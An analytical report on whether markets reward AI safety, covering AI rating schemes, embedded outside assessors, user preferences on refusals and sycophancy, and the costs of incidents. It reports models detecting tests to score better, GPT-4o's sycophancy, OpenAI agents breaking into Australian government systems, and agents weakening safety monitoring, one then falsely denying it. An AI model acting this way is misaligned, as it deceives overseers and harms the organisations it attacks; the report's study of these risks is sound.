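Singapore has run a cybersecurity labelling scheme for smart devices since 2020. Its four levels allow one product to rate higher than another. The lowest requires basic precautions, such as no shared default passwords and a supply of security updates, and the second adds requirements for how the maker designs the product. The top two require testing by an approved laboratory. Wi-Fi routers must reach at least the lowest level to be sold in Singapore, while the label is voluntary for most other devices. Finland, Germany and South Korea have agreed to recognise it, so a maker can use one assessment in several countries. However, sales data of the kind that Jin and Leslie used are missing for this scheme.

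The United States chose a simpler design and has made less progress. In March 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates communications equipment, approved the Cyber Trust Mark, a single mark with no levels and a code that buyers can scan for details. The commission later investigated UL Solutions, the company chosen to run the programme, over its links to China. UL withdrew in December 2025, before any product carried the mark. The first maker to earn a voluntary label gains little from it if customers have never seen the label before.

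### Ratings and certificates for AI

Four schemes for AI show how hard it is to meet all the conditions at once.

| Scheme | What it measures | Who pays | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | How often a model gives unsafe answers to test questions | MLCommons, a consortium whose members include AI companies | Five grades, from poor to excellent |
| AI Safety Index | Companies' safety practices and disclosures | The Future of Life Institute, a charity | Letter grades |
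| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether an organisation manages AI risks systematically | The organisation seeking the certificate | Certified or not |
| AIUC-1 | The safeguards of an AI agent, through audits and technical tests | The company seeking the certificate | Certified or not |

AILuminate is the most like a crash test. It puts thousands of questions to a model in twelve categories of hazard, such as violent crime, hate and self-harm, and other AI models judge the answers. To be graded "excellent", a model must give unsafe answers less than 0.1% of the time, while the lower grades depend on comparison with a set of reference models. When MLCommons published the first results in December 2024, no model was excellent and grades ranged from very good to poor, so a buyer could tell models apart. But a model with a good grade may still send an accounting firm's files to the wrong person, and much of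 what AILuminate measures is harm to third parties, which the firm has little reason to pay to prevent. The grade is also based on ordinary questions, and in a later trial benchmark from MLCommons, safety scores fell by an average of about 20 percentage points when testers used known tricks to get round a model's safeguards.

For the AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts grades the companies themselves. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, and several companies got a D. The companies don't pay for their grades, so the panel can give bad ones. But the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, campaigns for stricter control of AI, so a company with a D can dismiss the institute as an opponent. A C+ for a company's plans to prevent a catastrophe also doesn't help the accounting firm judge which assistant will leak less.

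ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. To certify an organisation, auditors check whether it has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and corrected problems. Two companies can both pass even if one's assistant leaks data ten times as often as the other's. The organisation chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, though accreditation bodies supervise auditors. Anthropic and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all certified, so customers can't use the certificate to rank them.

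AIUC-1 comes closest to covering what the accounting firm wants to know. It applies to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, and requires repeated tests for problems such as data leaks and invented facts. Its creator, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also arranges insurance for certified agents, so it has a reason to avoid certifying bad ones. Like the ISO certificate, AIUC-1 gives a pass instead of a ranking, so a certified developer gains nothing from further improvement until the requirements rise.

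No published study has shown that any of the four changed what customers bought, whereas tax records showed that restaurant grades did. Some business buyers require certificates from their suppliers, which gives developers a reason to meet the minimum standard but does not make them compete to exceed it.

These differences stem from a problem of measurement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the benchmark. By contrast, the carmakers that reinforced one side of their cars did make that side safer.

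### Assessors inside the laboratories

AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine their work and publish a judgement instead of a safety grade. The best-known assessor is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the risk report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence.

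This check was limited because the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. It did neither, and the criticism in the review suggests that METR did not soften its conclusions for Anthropic. But readers who see only published reviews cannot tell how many unfavorable ones have been vetoed.

Anthropic has since agreed to broader terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's, and stated that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto what the METR staff publish but can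 require them to remove certain sensitive information.

Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind an assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

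Readers who cannot see the evidence behind an assessment have to trust the assessor, so the assessment is itself a credence good. Partly for this reason, Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues for publishing as much evidence as possible. Outside scientists could then tell good evaluators from bad ones, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. But competitors may be able to use the same details that outsiders need to check the work.

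METR's independence is also in dispute. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which may help with staffing. The money does not give METR the kind of authority that restaurant inspectors had in Los Angeles, where restaurants could not turn them away.

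OpenAI's agreements are narrower. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them under control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain publicly the limits of Apollo's work as essential to the agreement.

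NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the pilot's limits with the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that the restrictions might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. If so, a finding of no problems could mean either that the models behaved well or that Apollo could not look in the right places.

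Assessors can improve safety without influencing customers. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI can fix the weaknesses even if nobody else reads about them.

The companies also show signs of rivalry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Altman's promise as a response to a similar one from Anthropic, though he thinks the pilot falls short of it. The companies may have been competing for approval from governments, investors or their own researchers, and nothing indicates that either gained customers. Customers would struggle to compare the two anyway, because the assessors had different access, asked different questions and wrote reports instead of giving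 grades.

### When a model suspects a test

Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose that two assistants each leak a file once in 1,000 real tasks. The first cannot tell tests from real work, so it also leaks once in 1,000 test tasks. The second recognises 90% of tests and leaks nothing in those, so it leaks only once in 10,000 test tasks. The second assistant gets the better grade, and buyers who trust that grade pay more for it even though it is no safer.

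Volkswagen did something similar on purpose. Its diesel cars contained software, exposed in 2015, that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. With AI, this can happen without anyone intending it, because developers who choose among versions of a model by their test results may unknowingly favour one that is good at spotting tests. This danger grows as the market rewards good grades more strongly.

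Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives such awareness as one reason that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. Another is that the most serious incidents may happen earlier, while a company is using the model internally. Apollo's pilot therefore includes how models behave during training and everyday use at OpenAI, where they have less reason to suspect a test. This evidence is harder to fake than a benchmark score, but it comes from inside one company, and outsiders can't easily turn it into a grade that buyers could use to compare that company with its rivals.

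## Do people choose AI assistants for their safety?

People who use AI assistants say safety matters to them, and in one choice experiment they put a high price on keeping human reviewers out of their conversations. But when they rate actual answers, they favour long and agreeable ones and mark down refusals. Most of this evidence comes from people choosing for themselves, while employees often use whatever assistant their employer has bought.

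### What users assume

In *User satisfaction with the service quality of ChatGPT*, Young, Lee and Hong (2024) surveyed 200 people using Kano's method. They found must-be, performance and attractive features among ChatGPT's qualities, and concluded that improving the must-be features does little for satisfaction. That conclusion is true almost by definition, since must-be features have low satisfaction coefficients. Chapman and Callegaro's tests suggest that 200 is about the minimum sample for stable categories.

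Users' comments give a similar impression. Tong, Noor and Zainol (2025), in *Generative AI Performance with DeepSeek*, analysed 953 comments from users of DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant that led the app download rankings in early 2025. The users cared most about conversation, languages and accuracy. Data privacy came up mainly in connection with China, which suggests that people raised it when they had a particular reason to distrust the seller. But someone who doesn't mention privacy may take it for granted or may not care about it, and the comments don't show which.

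Users may also take for granted that an assistant will choose as they would. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. Participants made decisions about taking risks, waiting for money, sharing it and playing against others. They then predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for coming close. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the participants' choices than to the model's. Participants also expected the model to share their personal tastes, so someone who avoided risk tended to predict that the model would too. Participants with more experience of AI did not predict any better.

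He and his colleagues use a simple model to show how this mistake can hurt users. Suppose someone can make a decision themselves, at a cost of $20 in time and attention, or hand it to a biased AI. In the model, the loss from a bad match grows with the square of the bias, so a user who thinks the bias is half its true size expects only a quarter of the true loss. If the true loss is $100, this user expects to lose $25 and makes the decision themselves. Now suppose the developer improves the AI and the true loss falls to $60. The user expects to lose $15, delegates the decision, and ends up $40 worse off than before the improvement.

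The experiment covered economic choices, most of them matters of taste, and a model isn't dangerous just because it divides money differently from its user. Still, users who assume an assistant shares their judgement have less reason to ask what safeguards it has.

People don't assume that AI assistants are always right. The security-software company F-Secure (2026) surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and Britain, and 89.5% felt responsible for checking a chatbot's answers. Even so, 35.5% of users rarely or never checked an answer that sounded confident.

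Many people seem to leave broader ethical questions about AI to someone else. For *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), Carroll, Zhou and colleagues asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between imaginary AI systems for medical treatment, bank loans or education. Each system had four of eleven ethical qualities. Privacy, fairness and transparency were the most popular, ahead of avoiding harm, the quality closest to safety. But the largest group, 47% of participants, had no particular preference except that someone should be responsible for how the system works. Carroll and colleagues call this group "ethically disengaged" and think it defers to regulators. Its members may expect the law to guarantee a minimum level of safety, or they may have found the eleven descriptions hard to tell apart. None of the systems had a price, so the experiment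 can't show how much anyone would pay for these qualities.

### What users would pay for privacy

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) did include prices. Zou, who works for the marketing-analytics company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American adults in June 2026 who had used an AI assistant in the past month. The results are weighted by age and education to match American AI users as a whole.

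Each respondent made six choices between two hypothetical subscription plans and could refuse both. The plans differed in price and in whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the developer trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. These features varied at random, so their effects on choice can be compared with the effect of price. Removing human review made respondents 11.6 percentage points more likely to choose a plan, while each extra dollar a month made them about one point less likely to choose it. Zou estimates that respondents would therefore pay $11.20 more a month to avoid human review.

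| Feature of the plan | Value per month | Tasks that are not sensitive | Highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | About the same | About the same |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

People valued privacy more for sensitive tasks, as they would if they were weighing a risk. If they had merely approved of privacy, they might have given the same answer for every task.

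The dollar figures are less reliable than the ranking because nobody had to pay. They also exclude the choices in which respondents refused both plans, so they describe people who would subscribe to something. Respondents could also take each plan's description as true, whereas real subscribers can't see whether anyone at the company is reading their conversations. A developer would have to prove that nobody is before it could hope to collect the $11.20.

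Privacy is only one part of safety. An assistant whose conversations nobody reviews may still give dangerous medical advice or help a fraudster. Developers also use human reviewers to investigate misuse, so users may be willing to pay to remove a safeguard for other people.

Outside the experiment, only 18% of users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection, though over 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations. About 60% did not know whether their assistant's developer trained on what they typed.

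Zou attributes this gap to a lack of information. The survey counted how many of five protective steps each person had taken, such as deleting old conversations or using temporary chats. With other factors held constant, people who knew the training policy had taken 0.34 more steps than those who did not, while each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more steps.

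However, that comparison depends on the units. Someone at the top of the concern scale had taken about 0.67 more steps than someone at the bottom, twice the difference associated with knowledge. In practice, concern poorly distinguishes active users from passive ones, partly because nearly everyone reports it. People who already want to protect their data also have a reason to look up the policy, so their knowledge may not be what led them to act. Clearer disclosure could make privacy profitable if ignorance holds users back, but it will change much less if they are ignorant because they care too little to look.

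### Trusted by many, chosen by few

The same survey asked people to rank AI assistants by trustworthiness. Of the 592 respondents who ranked both Anthropic's Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher. Claude also ranked above Google's Gemini, by 66% to 34%. Yet Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini.

Claude's smaller reach explains part of this difference. About 34% of respondents had used it in the past month, compared with 86% for ChatGPT. But although Claude won the trust rankings, only about one in five of its users had made it their main assistant, compared with roughly two in three for ChatGPT.

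Capability seems to matter more than safety when people choose an assistant. Among people who use AI for coding, 33% mainly used Claude for it, nearly as many as the 39% who used ChatGPT. Claude's users were slightly more likely than ChatGPT's to have a paid plan (34% against 32%), but the difference is too small to attribute to trust.

Among Claude's users, 76% placed it in their top three for trustworthiness, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. Zou describes this as trust earned through use, but acknowledges that trusting people may be more likely to adopt it. It also isn't clear what respondents meant by trust. A programmer whose code works may call the assistant trustworthy without having thought about safety.

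### What people say and what they reward

A survey can't show how much weight people give to safety when they have real answers in front of them. PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, has both kinds of evidence. Participants first rated the importance of various qualities in an AI model. They then typed their own prompts, rated up to four models' answers to each, and explained their choices. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people. Their averages, on scales that run up to 100, include the following:

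| Quality | Importance in general | How well the chosen answer did | Importance as a reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | 81.6 | 82.6 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | 79.2 | 79.4 |
| Well written | 86.8 | 84.4 | 82.6 |
| Safe | 80.5 | 85.1 | 72.1 |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76.0 | 68.8 | 66.0 |
| Creative | 69.8 | 63.7 | 62.1 |
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | 74.2 | 67.0 |

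Participants rated the answers they chose higher on safety than on anything else, but safety came fourth among their reasons for choosing them. The two scores differ by 13 points for safety, the largest gap in the table, and by about one point for helpfulness. We would expect this if people took safety for granted, because safety can't help anyone choose between four answers that all seem safe. Many of the prompts may also have been so harmless that no answer could have been unsafe.

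Chen and colleagues then compared the text of answers that the same person received to the same prompt. Length had the strongest effect. An answer one standard deviation longer than usual scored 5.6 points higher, while one with one standard deviation more refusal or disclaimer language scored 2.1 points lower. Warnings and other cautious phrases made almost no difference to the rating and didn't make an answer seem safer. A developer that adds warnings therefore shouldn't expect users to notice that it is being careful.

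People who said a quality was a high priority gave higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on that quality. The effect averaged about one point across the seven qualities. A reputation for safety might therefore win over users who care about safety, even if no particular phrase in an answer does.

### Refusals

An assistant's most visible safety feature is refusing requests. Pasch (2025) measured how people react to refusals in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, using nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a program to sort the rest. The program separated ethical refusals, in which the model objects to the request, from technical ones, in which it lacks the ability or information to help.

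| Type of answer | Share of all votes won | Share won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Even ordinary answers won well under half the time because voters can declare a tie. Pasch suggests that ethical refusals annoy people more than technical ones because people feel judged, whereas a technical refusal only reflects a limitation. Voters were more forgiving when the prompt was clearly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed their request.

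The penalty for refusing is probably smaller in everyday use than in these votes. A voter sees the refusal next to another model's answer, whereas someone who uses only one assistant may never learn that another would have helped. Ethical and technical refusals also occur on different prompts, so the difference between 8% and 16% may be partly due to what people asked for.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, comes closer to measuring cause and effect by using the randomness in AI models' responses. By chance, the same model may refuse one person's request and fulfil a nearly identical one from someone else, so any difference in what the two people do next is probably due to the refusal. Kireyev analysed chat logs from 15 models. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data, a refusal made people 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The largest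 drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six combinations, which include GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, showed no clear effect.

Users who leave a conversation may return the next day, and some may stay despite being dissatisfied. Kireyev attributes the only positive estimate to persistent users who kept retrying a refused request. The overall loss may also be small. If an assistant refuses a request in one conversation in 100 and a tenth of those users give up because of it, refusals cut short one conversation in 1,000. The loss would be larger for companion and role-play apps, whose users encounter refusals more often.

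Refusals can also protect the user. An accountant is better off with an assistant that refuses a tax question it can't answer than with one that invents a rule. But in the experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals. Explaining the refusals raised satisfaction considerably, though people who received explained refusals were still slightly less satisfied overall than people who received no refusals.

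In the user study reported in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people judged refusals much more by how the assistant refused than by whether it had a good reason to. Flat refusals drew the worst reactions and partial help the mildest. The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people thought the response was, while whether the user's motive was innocent or harmful explained 0.04%.

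Even so, a developer whose models often refuse requests can still keep its market. *User preferences for large language model refusals*, which models how people choose on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), finds that proprietary models refuse more often than open-source ones but give better answers and have larger market shares. Users who dislike refusals apparently accept them to get better answers, much as buyers of a 1956 Chevrolet accepted less safety for its looks and engine.

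### Flattery

AI models tend to agree with their users and praise them more than is warranted, which researchers call sycophancy. It becomes a safety problem when an assistant praises a bad decision that a user is about to make. Because flattery often satisfies users, the market may reward sycophancy.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 participants two years after the original PRISM study and had them talk to four models. Participants didn't know which model was which. Two of the models had received extra training on PRISM participants' ratings, and people rated these two 4.3 and 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale than the model they were based on. The extra training also made them half a point more sycophantic on a ten-point scale. Each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, after controlling for length and other traits.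 Sycophancy may therefore account for about 1.1 points of the two models' advantage, or roughly a fifth to a quarter.

Participants also stated the most they would pay for each model per week, up to $10. They bid 33 to 43 cents more for the two models trained on ratings than for the original. The bids were hypothetical. The preferred models also gave longer and more specific answers, so the difference in bids can't be attributed to flattery alone.

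OpenAI had already followed such signals in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. After the update was released on 25 April 2025, the model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. People were soon sharing examples of its absurd praise, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained its mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well on standard tests before release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of users'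 positive response, a decision it later called wrong.

Users appeared to approve of the model in the trial but complained loudly once it was in general use. One likely reason is that people enjoy a single flattering answer but realise after a week of them that the praise is worthless. The fault was obvious enough for users to notice, and OpenAI acted within days. A subtler bias towards agreement might have passed the same trial and stayed in the product.

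*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that users don't want ever more flattery. Its experiment had 1,500 participants and covered 30 kinds of decision, from investing to giving money away. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning, and a version instructed to be more sycophantic was 59 points more likely. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this was statistically weaker. Their answers about using it again could affect which chatbot they actually got.

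The ordinary chatbot's bias also did less harm than most experts expected. On average, the chatbot moved people away from their initial leaning, apparently because its useful information outweighed its flattery. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the opposite.

These results can be reconciled with PRISM-X if people like a moderate amount of agreement. The models in PRISM-X became only slightly more sycophantic, while Conlon and Schwardmann doubled their chatbot's bias. They suggest that current models may already be close to the level of agreement users like best. If so, developers have no commercial reason to add flattery or to remove what is already there.

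### Safeguards that users notice

Suppose the accounting firm's assistant leaks a file once in 10,000 tasks. A new check would halve that risk but wrongly block one task in 200. An employee who gives the assistant 500 tasks would run into two or three wrongful blocks. The check would also have a 2.5% chance of preventing a leak, but the employee would never find out if it did. If a wrongful block wastes $2 of working time and a leak costs $1,000, the check costs $5 and saves $25 on average, but the employee experiences only the cost.

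A visible safeguard can therefore look like a defect, or in Kano's terms a reverse attribute. If the developer achieved the same protection by storing files more securely, the employee would have no reason to complain about it or praise it. The extra price v in the firm's condition for taking a precaution would be negative for the check and zero for the secure storage.

This gives developers a good reason to make their safeguards more precise. Reducing wrongful blocks from one in 200 to one in 1,000 would save the employee $4, and the employee would notice. But a developer can also reduce wrongful blocks by making the check less strict, and the employee couldn't tell which change the developer had made until a file leaked.

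Even a fully informed user may see a safeguard that protects strangers as only a nuisance. Chatbot Arena voters were not completely selfish, since they penalised refusals less when a request was plainly sensitive, but they still usually preferred the model that answered.

Users welcome some visible safeguards. The plans in Zou's experiment promised privacy at purchase and did not interrupt anyone afterwards, and respondents valued that promise highly. People may also like a safeguard that leaves them in charge. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do, such as booking travel or managing money. Many were happy for the agent to do much of the work as long as they kept oversight or the final say. An assistant that asks before it sends an email may therefore please someone writing to an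 important client but irritate someone with fifty routine messages.

Wheeler and colleagues found that trust in an agent predicted how much people were willing to delegate to it. Concern about privacy did not predict this when the analysis controlled for trust and other factors. Privacy may still matter to people, because if worrying about it makes them trust an agent less, controlling for trust would hide that effect.

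Many people who don't use AI have objections other than safety, though better safety could attract some non-users. In F-Secure's survey, 51.4% of non-users said that even a strong security guarantee would not persuade them to use a chatbot. F-Secure sells security products, so it had no commercial reason to understate the appeal of such a guarantee.

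## What do AI companies lose when a safety failure becomes public?

Published figures show little sign that customers leave an AI company after a safety failure. The heaviest losses have come when regulators could stop a product or investors would no longer fund it. Four failures are documented well enough to compare. Character.AI runs an app for talking to invented characters, and families blamed it for the deaths of young users. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computer systems in 2026. Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of real people. A car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged an injured pedestrian in 2023.

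| | Character.AI | OpenAI's agents | Grok's images | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | About 20 million a month in 2025, 12 million in 2026 | 1.2 billion a week in September 2026 | Record share of the app market | Service stopped, so riders had no choice |
| Revenue | Rose to $5.3 million a month | Effect unknown | Effect unknown | Fares fell to zero |
| Contracts and partners | Possible buyers stayed away | No cancellation known | No cancellation known | Uber signed a deal ten months later |
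| Valuation | From over $1 billion to bids of about $52 million | Effect unknown | $250 billion a month later | From $30 billion to closure |
| Regulators | Inquiries and state lawsuits | Australian investigation | Two countries blocked it for some weeks | California suspended its permits |
| Recovery | Bankrupt after two years | No visible loss of users | Within about a month | Never reopened to the public |

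### Character.AI's decline

Former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue. In September 2024 the founders and dozens of employees left for Google, which paid $2.7 billion as part of the deal. The company had therefore lost some of what investors had valued before the first lawsuit.

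That lawsuit came a few weeks later, when a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had taken his own life in 2024 after months of intimate conversations with the app's characters. The company had described the app as safe for anyone aged 13 or over. Reporters soon found characters devoted to suicide. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes one that discouraged a reporter from calling a helpline. Other families sued too.

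A year after the first lawsuit, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November 2025, starting with a limit of two hours a day. The company told Fortune (2025) that it was responding at least partly to regulators' inquiries. Fortune (2026) noted that the ban may also have protected the company from further lawsuits. Character.AI settled with several families in January 2026, but state governments continued to sue. Kentucky Attorney General (2026) accused the company of encouraging suicide and exposing children to sexual content, and Pennsylvania sued in May over a character that posed as a licensed psychiatrist.

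On 12 October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy. In its notice to users, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and did not mention a loss of users.

### How much of the fall came from lost users?

The number of users seems to have fallen. When the company announced the ban, its then chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said it had about 20 million monthly users, of whom fewer than 10% gave their age as under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. A year later his successor, Colin Adams, told the bankruptcy court that the app had about 12 million users. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, notes that Adams did not say whether he had counted before or after the ban.

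If the two counts are comparable, 8 million people left. At most 2 million of them had said they were minors, so the ban on those users would explain no more than a quarter of the fall. The ban's full effect may be larger, because children often give a false age. Adults may have left because the deaths disturbed them, but the company had also introduced advertising, switched to cheaper AI models and begun checking ages. Nobody has published a survey of people who stopped using the app, so their reasons are unknown.

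Revenue rose throughout. The figures below come from Adams's declaration, as reported by Rijo and by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), whose computing-cost figures come from the news site 404 Media.

| Monthly figure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription revenue | $0.6 million (January 2024) | $2.8 million (August 2026) |
| Advertising revenue | $0.5 million (July 2025) | $2.5 million (August 2026) |
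| Spending on computing | $13.8 million (2024) | $7.0 million (January to August 2026) |

Subscriptions brought in nearly five times as much after the deaths became public as before. Adams attributed the growth partly to more marketing, and revenue might have grown faster without the scandal. But the people who stayed were very attached to the app, using it for an average of two hours a day.

The loss of users does not fully explain Character.AI's bankruptcy. In August 2026 the company earned $5.3 million and lost between $8 million and $9 million. At about 44 cents of revenue per user, the 8 million users it had lost would have brought in roughly $3.5 million more. The company would still have lost about $5 million a month, and more after paying for the computing those users needed. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that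 the company itself considered the business unsustainable even without its legal problems.

Character.AI was losing money every month and depended on investors, and the lawsuits frightened them away. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) describes a later banker's court declaration, which says that a bank approached about 28 possible buyers or partners from August 2025. They found the product and its users impressive, but thought that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great". The bank received one proposal, which the company could not use. The banker wanted to persuade the judge that a short auction would be enough, so he had a reason to stress how thorough the earlier search had been. Even so, his explanation is the most direct evidence of how the deaths hurt the company. Many AI companies lose money, but the largest have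 been able to raise more.

Many employees also resigned, according to Bot Mutiny, because they doubted that the company would survive. The evidence does not show how many were worried about the lawsuits and how many about the monthly losses.

### The December auction

Character.AI owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Disney had ordered the company in 2025 to stop using Disney characters. It offered $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology and for certain legal claims, but this would not have kept the app running.

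A newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs then bid $10 million for the app and its users' data. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that 42 state attorneys general tried to block the sale because the data included the chats of 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. The judge allowed the offer as the auction's opening bid only after Character.AI agreed to reveal its backer, an investment firm called Octave Advisors.

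Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million, of which $24.7 million was in cash, according to The News International (2026). Character.ai promised that the buyer will not receive any data from users under 18 (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

Together with Disney's $20 million, the bids come to about 5% of the 2023 valuation. But the price of the app more than tripled in three weeks, after 28 earlier candidates had produced no usable offer. Buyers in a bankruptcy sale can usually leave the seller's old debts and lawsuits behind. If that is why bidders appeared, those liabilities had deterred buyers more than the app or its users had.

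### OpenAI's agents

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model that was not working for any customer got into four Australian government systems, including a website with statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It had found a way to make the server run its instructions without a password. The government said the model had reached non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

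OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, while reviewing old training and testing records after another of its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public inbox that staff checked once a day. OpenAI later said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have written sooner.

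The breach was one of many. By 26 September, OpenAI had sent warnings to more than 100 organizations (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). In October it disclosed four more incidents, including two that it rated critical but had taken months to find or disclose (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it.

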